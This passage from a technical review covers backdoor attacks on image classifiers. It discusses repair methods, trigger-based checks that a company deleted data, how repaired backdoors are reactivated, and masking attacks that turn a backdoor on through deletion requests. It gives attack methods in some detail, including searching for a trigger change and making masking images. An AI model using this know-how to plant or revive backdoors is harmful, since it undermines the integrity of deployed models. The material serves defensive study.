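| Method | Poison rate | 100 images | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 97.1 / 81.6 | 89.8 / 83.3 | 99.9 / 79.9 | 86.7 / 81.6 | 66.1 / 81.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 10% | 88.3 / 76.7 | 68.7 / 83.4 | 77.0 / 82.8 | 74.5 / 83.2 | 27.8 / 80.2 |
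| Fine-tuning, last layers | 1% | 97.1 / 81.4 | 88.8 / 83.4 | 98.9 / 80.2 | 85.4 / 83.5 | 25.7 / 81.0 |
| Fine-tuning, last layers | 10% | 88.5 / 76.8 | 69.2 / 83.4 | 77.4 / 82.7 | 76.0 / 83.3 | 31.6 / 82.5 |
| Attention distillation | 1% | 5.8 / 81.3 | 7.5 / 74.4 | 7.6 / 68.2 | 7.4 / 65.8 | 15.4 / 62.2 |
| Attention distillation | 10% | 6.4 / 79.2 | 3.3 / 80.6 | 4.5 / 79.5 | 3.8 / 82.1 | 4.5 / 84.4 |
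| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1% | 96.2 / 67.0 | 75.5 / 43.6 | 97.9 / 47.7 | 93.7 / 70.1 | 33.9 / 83.6 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 10% | 7.3 / 69.9 | 3.0 / 70.2 | 3.1 / 84.6 | 3.4 / 86.3 | 4.2 / 86.1 |
| I-BAU | 1% | 99.6 / 88.2 | 98.7 / 87.0 | 3.2 / 86.6 | 2.2 / 83.7 | 4.4 / 78.6 |
| I-BAU | 10% | 3.9 / 86.7 | 5.3 / 86.4 | 5.2 / 86.0 | 3.5 / 85.4 | 4.5 / 80.6 |

Aramandla recommends attention distillation and adversarial neuron pruning when clean images are scarce, and describes I-BAU as unstable because on other triggers its gradients often exploded and ruined the model. On the patch trigger, however, I-BAU has the best results in the table. With 500 clean images, it removed the backdoor at both poison rates (1% and 10%) and lowered accuracy by at most about two points. Pruning worked well at 10% but failed at 1%, even with 3,000 images.

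Some figures are erratic. At a poison rate of 1%, fine-tuning did worse with 500 images than with 250, and attention distillation lost more accuracy as the number of clean images grew. Aramandla tuned I-BAU closely in only a few experiments, so I-BAU's sudden improvement between 250 and 500 images may come from the settings rather than the extra data.

Hsieh and colleagues found another way that repairing a network with clean images can go wrong. They pass a few clean images, sometimes only four, through the network and use the activations to rescale the weights in its later layers. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the attack success rate of a ResNet-18 from 94.53% to 0.3%. But the network's accuracy on clean images of the target class was 0.14%, because it had almost stopped predicting that class. A brief round of fine-tuning raised that accuracy to 55.02%, but it also raised the attack success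 rate to 23.09%. With VGG16, rescaling reduced the attack success rate to zero, and fine-tuning brought it back to 92.17%.

### Choosing between the approaches

A company that trains its own classifier on images from the web can use Anti-Backdoor Learning from the start, without knowing whether any of them are poisoned. If the model is already trained, Δ-Influence is the better choice, provided that the company still has the training data and someone has found an image that the model misclassifies because of the patch. The company should then retrain without the flagged images rather than use gradient ascent on them, which would damage the model because most of them are likely to be clean. For a patch trigger, Δ-Influence can also start from a poisoned training image instead of the misclassified test image, because both contain the same pattern.

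Someone with only the finished model and a few hundred clean images should first try to reconstruct the trigger. A small, fixed patch is the easiest kind to find, and the defender can stamp the recovered pattern on test images to estimate the attack success rate before and after the repair. If the search finds no class with an unusually small pattern, the defender can use I-BAU, which has the best results on a patch among the methods that use only clean images, though most of the evidence comes from one thesis that used a larger and fainter patch. The defender then has no trigger to test with, but can still check the accuracy of each class to make sure the model recognises all of them.

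## When the success rate after unlearning misleads

A low attack success rate (ASR) after unlearning shows that a particular trigger no longer works on a particular model. Even then, the company may have kept the data behind the trigger, the backdoor may return, and further unlearning may raise the rate.

### Checking a deletion with a planted trigger

Users who plant a trigger in their own photographs can later check whether a company has deleted them. Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, devised this test, which has four steps:

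1. Before handing over the photographs, the user picks a trigger and a target label at random, stamps the trigger on some of the images and changes their labels.
2. Once the company has trained the model, the user sends it stamped test images. The share that gets the target label is an estimate of p, the hit rate while the data are in the model.
3. The user estimates q, the hit rate without the data, by stamping a different random pattern on the test images. If the model was already available before the user handed over any data, they can test their own trigger on it then.
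4. The user requests deletion, sends n more stamped images and counts the hits.

Sommer and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 images among 500 simulated users. One user in twenty took part in the check and stamped half of their images by setting four randomly chosen colour values to the maximum. The average hit rate was 95.67% for users whose data were in the model and 7.75% for users whose data were not.

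Suppose that q is 0.10, p is 0.95 and the user sends 30 images. They should expect about 3 hits if the company deleted the data and 28 or 29 if it did not. For a hit rate r, the probability of exactly k hits is

P(k) = C(30, k) × r^k × (1 − r)^(30 − k)

where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 30 images. The user first decides how often they are willing to accuse an honest company, say at most once in 1,000 cases. If the data are gone, the probability of nine or more hits is 0.0020, which is too high, and the probability of ten or more is 0.0005. The user should therefore accuse the company only if there are at least ten hits. A company that kept the data would escape with nine or fewer, which has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²¹.

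| Images sent | Hits needed to accuse | Chance of accusing an honest company | Chance of missing a dishonest one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.0005 | 4 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 30 | 18 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

These tiny probabilities are reliable only if p and q are known exactly. Sommer and colleagues found a few users with high hit rates even though the model had never seen their data, probably because another user had picked a similar trigger and the same target label. On CIFAR-10, a single user had a 3.8% chance of getting a test that misses a dishonest company more than once in 1,000 cases. When three users pooled their results, that chance fell below 0.001%.

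The company also must not know who is sending the images. Otherwise it could answer that user from a separate model trained without their data. If the company keeps training the model on new data, the trigger's effect may fade without any unlearning, so the user should measure p shortly before the request and run the test soon after it.

### Losing the trigger but keeping the data

A low attack success rate after a deletion request is much weaker evidence that the company deleted the data than a high rate is that it didn't, because the company may have only disabled the trigger.

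Sommer and colleagues tested the case of a company using Neural Cleanse, a trigger reconstruction method, to suppress its users' triggers. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell to 75.90% for undeleted data, compared with 10.99% for deleted data. A user testing 30 images would still miss the deception only about once in seven million cases. Sommer and colleagues acknowledge that the test would fail against a defence that removed the trigger completely, but point out that the user would notice, because the trigger would not work before the deletion request either.

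That reply assumes that the company applies the defence from the start. If it waits for the deletion request before repairing the model, the user sees a high hit rate followed by a low one, just as after a real deletion. Some repairs work well enough for this, such as I-BAU, which made a patch trigger almost useless in the Cambridge thesis without removing any training samples. Repairing the model would be harder if many users each had a different trigger, and Neural Cleanse did become less effective as more users took part. But the company could also look for the stamped images, delete only those and keep the rest of the user's photographs.

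In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider a stricter check, in which the company must hand over a record of its retraining. The record lists the parameters after each step and the images used, so an auditor can repeat the calculation. Their dishonest company does retrain, but whenever a batch would have included a deleted image, it substitutes the most similar remaining image with the same label. The record contains no deleted images and passes the audit.

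The company also passes the trigger test. If the deleted image is a ship stamped with the trigger and labelled "aeroplane", the substitute is normally a real aeroplane without the trigger, so the network never learns the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the user would believe the data were gone with probability 0.997, compared with 0.998 after honest retraining.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows that a company can break the rules and pass both checks, but gives little evidence that it can keep much of value by doing so. They compared F1 scores, a measure of classification quality, averaged over the classes. On the deleted CIFAR-10 images, the original model scored 100%, honest retraining 83.60% and retraining with substitutes 82.40%. A model that had kept much information about those images should have scored higher than honest retraining. When the deletions were spread unevenly across the classes,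 the substitutes raised the score on test images from 65.22% to 67.34%, but the standard deviations, about six and four points, were larger than this gain.

In their other method, which does keep the data, the company skips the retraining and alters the record of the original training, recalculating only individual steps. The resulting model still scored 100% on the deleted images. An auditor who tolerates small numerical errors would accept most steps of the record, but the trigger test would expose the company almost every time. The test therefore detected the deception that kept the most information, and its main weakness is still that a company can repair the model on request.

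An honest company has no reason to suppress the trigger, so it can run the same test on itself. Sommer and colleagues suggest planting triggers to find bugs in a deletion procedure, using a spare label as the target so that the backdoor cannot affect real predictions.

### Repaired models that relearn the backdoor

A developer repairing a model cares more about whether the backdoor can return than about whether it was deleted. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took repaired models with a low ASR and briefly trained them again on a few poisoned samples. The repairs included adversarial neuron pruning, I-BAU and three other methods that work from clean images or reconstructed triggers. The backdoors used the BadNets patch and three other triggers.

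The extra training took five passes over 1,000 images. Most were clean, and there were less than 1% as many poisoned samples as in the original training set, or fewer than 25 for CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 5%. A clean model given the same training kept a low ASR, so these images were too few to implant a new backdoor. The repaired models, however, regained a high ASR within the five passes. Averaged over the triggers, the recovery was about 82% for adversarial neuron pruning and 85% for the fine-tuning method FST, although both had looked excellent before the extra training.

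One repair, which Min and colleagues call exact purification, withstood the test. It fine-tunes the backdoored model on images that carry the real trigger but have their true labels. They regard it as impractical because a defender rarely knows the trigger. But a developer who has found some of the poisoned samples can do something similar by correcting their labels and fine-tuning on them, since those images contain the real trigger.

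To explain the difference, Min and colleagues mixed the parameters of the backdoored model, θ₀, with those of a repaired one, θ₁:

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₀ + tθ₁, for t between 0 and 1

They then measured the ASR of the mixtures. After exact purification, the ASR stayed at 2% or below until the backdoored model's share exceeded about 80%. With the other repairs, the ASR tended to rise above 20% once that share passed one half. Those repairs had apparently stopped as soon as the trigger failed, at a point where a little training could restore the backdoor.

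Their own method, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), pushes the model further away. It uses clean images and images with a reconstructed trigger, all correctly labelled, and updates the parameters by

θ ← θ − η × ∇L(θ + ρ(θ₀ − θ)/‖θ₀ − θ‖)

Here L is the average loss, η the learning rate and ρ a chosen distance. The method calculates the gradient at a point that lies ρ closer to the backdoored model, where the backdoor is still stronger, and applies it to the current parameters. Training therefore keeps working against the backdoor after the current model has stopped reacting to the trigger. A larger ρ gives better protection but somewhat lowers clean accuracy.

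The table gives the ASR for the patch alone, with a ResNet-18 and a poison rate of 5%.

| Dataset | Repair | Backdoored | After repair | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Exact purification | 99.99% | 0.94% | 1.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | PAM | 99.99% | 1.14% | 3.90% |
| CIFAR-100 | Exact purification | 99.51% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | PAM | 99.51% | 0.29% | 0.76% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Exact purification | 99.01% | 0.02% | 0.65% |
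| Tiny ImageNet | PAM | 99.01% | 0.06% | 7.81% |

On Tiny ImageNet, PAM had almost the same ASR as exact purification before the extra training, but twelve times the ASR of exact purification afterwards. No one could have predicted this difference from the ASR measured right after the repair.

These experiments do not cover gradient ascent on known poisoned samples or dampening methods such as Potion, so they don't show whether those methods share the weakness. Relearning also requires someone to supply new poisoned samples, for instance by contributing to a later round of training. But a backdoor can return without them: fine-tuning on clean images alone revived the one in the VGG16 network that Hsieh and colleagues had repaired.

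### Reaching the backdoor with a different trigger

An attacker who cannot retrain the model can still change the trigger they stamp on images. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) search for a change Δ to the trigger that makes a repaired model output the target class again. The same Δ has to work on all images, and a limit on its size keeps the new trigger close to the old one.

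How the attacker finds Δ depends on their access. If they have the model's parameters, they can follow the gradient. If they can only send images and read the scores, they can try random changes and keep those that raise the target class's score. If they can send very few queries, they can backdoor and repair their own models, find a Δ that works on all of them, and hope it also works on the model they are attacking. Zhu and colleagues report that such changes easily reactivated backdoors in models with a low ASR.

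They also measured how much of the backdoor remains inside a repaired model. They identify the neurons that react most to the trigger and compare the neurons' activations on stamped images across models, layer by layer, using a similarity score S. Their "backdoor existence coefficient" is

average over layers of (S_repaired − S_clean) / (S_backdoored − S_clean)

where each S is the similarity to the backdoored model. The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored model itself and 0 for a clean one. If a layer of the repaired model has a similarity of 0.8 and the same layer of the clean model has 0.3 (invented numbers), that layer contributes 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. Zhu and colleagues found high coefficients in repaired models whose ASR was close to zero, and concluded that the backdoor was dormant.

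The coefficient may overstate this. Unlike a separately trained clean model, a repaired model starts from the backdoored model's parameters, so some of the similarity probably comes from the shared starting point. The reactivation attacks are better evidence because they show the model giving the attacker's answer.

Min and colleagues built a similar attack that calculates a different change for each image, altering each colour value by at most 16 out of 255. They trained a small network to produce changes that make the repaired model respond as it would after relearning the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, this raised the ASR on stamped images by an average of 66.13 points, but the same kind of change had little effect on images without the trigger. The attacker needs a copy of the repaired model to retrain. Changes designed for one repair worked less often on models repaired in other ways, with an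 average ASR of 32.1%.

The first version of this attack also fooled clean models. Min and colleagues then penalised changes that worked on the exactly purified model, which they used as a stand-in for a clean one. With that penalty, the attack had a low ASR on clean models. A tester who doesn't compare against a clean model or a stand-in could mistake an ordinary adversarial example for a surviving backdoor.

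### Further checks for a 3×3 patch

For a patch, a tester can begin with simple variations that need no optimisation:

- **Position.** Move the patch by up to four pixels from its original corner, which gives 25 positions including the original, and try the other three corners. A convolutional filter that detects the patch in one place responds to it elsewhere too, and random crops and flips may have taught the network to react to several positions.
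- **Colour and opacity.** Swap the light and dark pixels, try other colours and raise the opacity to 100%, since a full-strength pattern can work where a faint one fails, as Tsipras and colleagues found.
- **Size.** Stamp squares from 2×2 to 5×5 pixels, keeping the pattern as similar as possible.

A stronger patch can expose a remaining backdoor effect that the original patch misses. Suppose, for example, the repaired network's score for "ship" on an image is 4 points higher than its score for "aeroplane". The original patch, at 70% opacity, adds 3.5 points to "aeroplane", so the answer is still "ship" and the image does not count towards the ASR. If the effect grows in proportion to the opacity, the full-strength patch adds 5 points and the answer changes to "aeroplane". The repair has weakened the link between the patch and the class only just enough to stop the original patch from changing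 the answer. Recording the average change in the target class's score, as well as the final answers, would reveal the remaining link without a stronger patch.

The tester should test the repaired model, the backdoored model and a clean model on the same images, stamped with every trigger variation. Only an ASR above the clean model's suggests a surviving backdoor. This comparison matters most for a 5×5 square, which hides more of the picture. With dozens of variations, it is better to find the one with the highest ASR on half of the test images and report its ASR on the other half.

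A short training run is a more demanding check. The tester makes two copies of the repaired model and trains each for five passes over 1,000 images, measuring the ASR after every pass. One copy gets only clean images, to see whether ordinary fine-tuning revives the backdoor. The other also gets a few poisoned samples. Under the limit set by Min and colleagues, that means at most four if the original attack used 500. The tester also puts a clean model through both runs. If its ASR rises just as fast, the test has implanted a new backdoor and doesn't show whether the old one remains. The tester should discard all the copies afterwards.

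Simple variations are weaker than the optimised changes in the two studies, so a model can pass these checks and still have a backdoor that a determined attacker could activate. The risk is greater when the attacker can download the repaired model and adjust the trigger to it. Someone who has put a sticker on a stop sign cannot easily do this for a model they have never seen.

### Deletions that switch a backdoor on

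An attacker can also contribute images whose removal makes the backdoor stronger. These masking images contain the trigger but have correct labels, so the network learns from them to ignore it. With enough masking images in the training set, the ASR is low and the model may pass an inspection. The attacker then asks the company to delete them, as privacy law allows. The poisoned samples remain, so the ASR rises after unlearning.

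Exact unlearning offers no protection here, because the remaining data contain the attack.

According to Alam and colleagues, Di and colleagues first demonstrated this kind of attack in 2023, but they needed full access to the target model to create their images. In 2024, Zihao Liu and colleagues needed only the target model's outputs, and UBA-Inf used a substitute model trained on other data. ReVeil, the attack by Alam and colleagues, requires no model. The attacker makes masking images by adding faint random noise to stamped images and keeping their true labels.

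The paper's experiments used five masking images for each poisoned sample. The table gives the attack success rate for the 3×3 checkerboard trigger and the average over four triggers, because the paper reports results after deletion mainly as averages.

| Dataset | Checkerboard, no masking | Checkerboard, masked | Four triggers, masked | Four triggers, after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 17.70% | 17.89% | 99.31% |
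| GTSRB | 99.99% | 7.57% | 6.62% | 96.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.01% | 10.30% | 9.24% | 93.75% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.89% | 18.68% | 11.57% | 95.23% |

The CIFAR-10 average after deletion is 99.31%, and no rate can exceed 100%, so the checkerboard's rate must have been at least 97.2%. Masking hardly affected clean accuracy. For the checkerboard on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 83.05% without masking and 83.04% with it.

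A masked rate of 17.70% is still high. A clean model with the same accuracy would send about 2% of stamped images to the target class by ordinary error, so anyone who knew the trigger would notice the difference. On CIFAR-10, the masked rate is close to the share of stamped training images with the false label, which is one in six (16.7%). With one masking image per poisoned sample, that share is 50% and the rate was 63.40%. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the rate on GTSRB was much lower with the same proportions.

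The poisoned samples in *ReVeil* have false labels, which an inspector might notice. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, from July 2026, instead keeps the original label on every image. Two generator networks create faint patterns that differ from image to image, so the trigger is not a patch. One set of patterns is added to images of the target class to implant the backdoor, and the other is added to images of other classes to mask it. The forget set contained 250 masking images for CIFAR-10 and 150 for ImageNet-10, a ten-class selection from ImageNet. PUMA, one of the three unlearning methods, estimates the influence of the deleted images and compensates by reweighting the remaining ones.

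| Dataset | Unlearning method | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SISA | 8.91% | 89.01% | 91.39% | 90.82% |
| CIFAR-10 | PUMA | 13.74% | 86.99% | 93.38% | 80.77% |
| CIFAR-10 | First-order | 12.67% | 87.87% | 93.35% | 83.24% |
| ImageNet-10 | SISA | 10.67% | 80.30% | 80.34% | 80.08% |
| ImageNet-10 | PUMA | 13.80% | 80.74% | 83.58% | 70.08% |
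| ImageNet-10 | First-order | 14.35% | 82.13% | 83.21% | 76.50% |

Not all of the rise comes from losing the masking images. The study includes controls for the first-order method on CIFAR-10, which here means gradient ascent on the forget set:

| Training data | Images unlearned | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | Random clean images | 3.93% | 7.29% |
| With trigger images, no masking | Random clean images | 60.72% | 83.64% |
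| With trigger and masking images | The unaltered originals of the masking images | 12.67% | 36.78% |
| With trigger and masking images | The masking images | 12.67% | 87.87% |

Unlearning the unaltered originals raised the ASR by 24 points, so about 51 of the 75 points depend on the masking images. In the second row, where the model has an ordinary, unmasked backdoor, unlearning harmless images raised the ASR by 23 points. Ascent damages the network's ability to recognize the objects in the pictures, which may leave the trigger with more influence over the output. A company that uses ascent to handle routine deletion requests could therefore strengthen a backdoor by accident, even if no attacker planned the deletions.

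Ascent can also explain why the masked model's attack success rate rose to 87.87%, well above the 60.72% of a model trained without masking images. Ascent pushes the network away from the true labels of images that resemble triggered ones, which can train it to respond to the trigger.

The SISA result on CIFAR-10 is harder to explain because SISA retrains and uses no gradient ascent. If the study's percentages refer to the whole training set, there were 500 trigger images and 1,500 masking images, and 1,250 masking images remained after the deletion, or 2.5 per trigger image. In the study's test of different proportions, two masking images per trigger image kept the ASR at 21.84%. An ASR of 89.01% after retraining is inconsistent with that result, unless the percentages refer to a smaller set of images or SISA's separate sub-models respond very differently. *ReVeil* has no such discrepancy,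 because the deletion there removed all the masking images and the ASR returned to about its unmasked level.

### Screening deletion requests

Alam and colleagues suggest that a company could judge whether a deletion request is malicious by examining the images in it and the model's outputs. They call this a naive defence and did not test it.

This check might work quite well for a fixed patch. If an attacker poisoned 500 images and used five masking images for each, the unlearning request would cover 2,500 images with the same pattern in the same corner. With a checkerboard at 70% opacity, the natural variation between images at those nine pixels would shrink to 30% of its usual size, and the added noise is too faint to hide this. The company could recover the pattern from these images, stamp it on test images and compare the ASR before and after unlearning on a copy of the model.

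The clean-label attack is much harder to screen for. The request may contain only 250 images, all with correct labels and no common patch, and an attacker could spread them over many small requests. Even if the company finds a request suspicious, it may be legally obliged to delete personal data whatever the requester intends. It could delete everything the contributor supplied, including any poisoned samples, but an attacker with two accounts could submit the poison from one and the masking images from the other.

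The company can also search the model for a backdoor again after each large deletion. Masking defeated the detectors in *ReVeil*. Neural Cleanse, for example, flags a backdoor when its anomaly score is 2 or more. For the checkerboard on CIFAR-10, the score was 2.12 with one masking image per poisoned sample and 1.77 with three. Once the masking images are gone, the patch is an ordinary strong backdoor again, the kind Neural Cleanse finds most easily.

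This second search is less promising against the clean-label attack. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* tested STRIP, a detector that blends an image with others and checks whether the prediction stays the same. STRIP could not reliably recognise triggered images even after the deletion. Fine-pruning lowered the activated model's ASR only after removing so many neurons that clean accuracy fell substantially.
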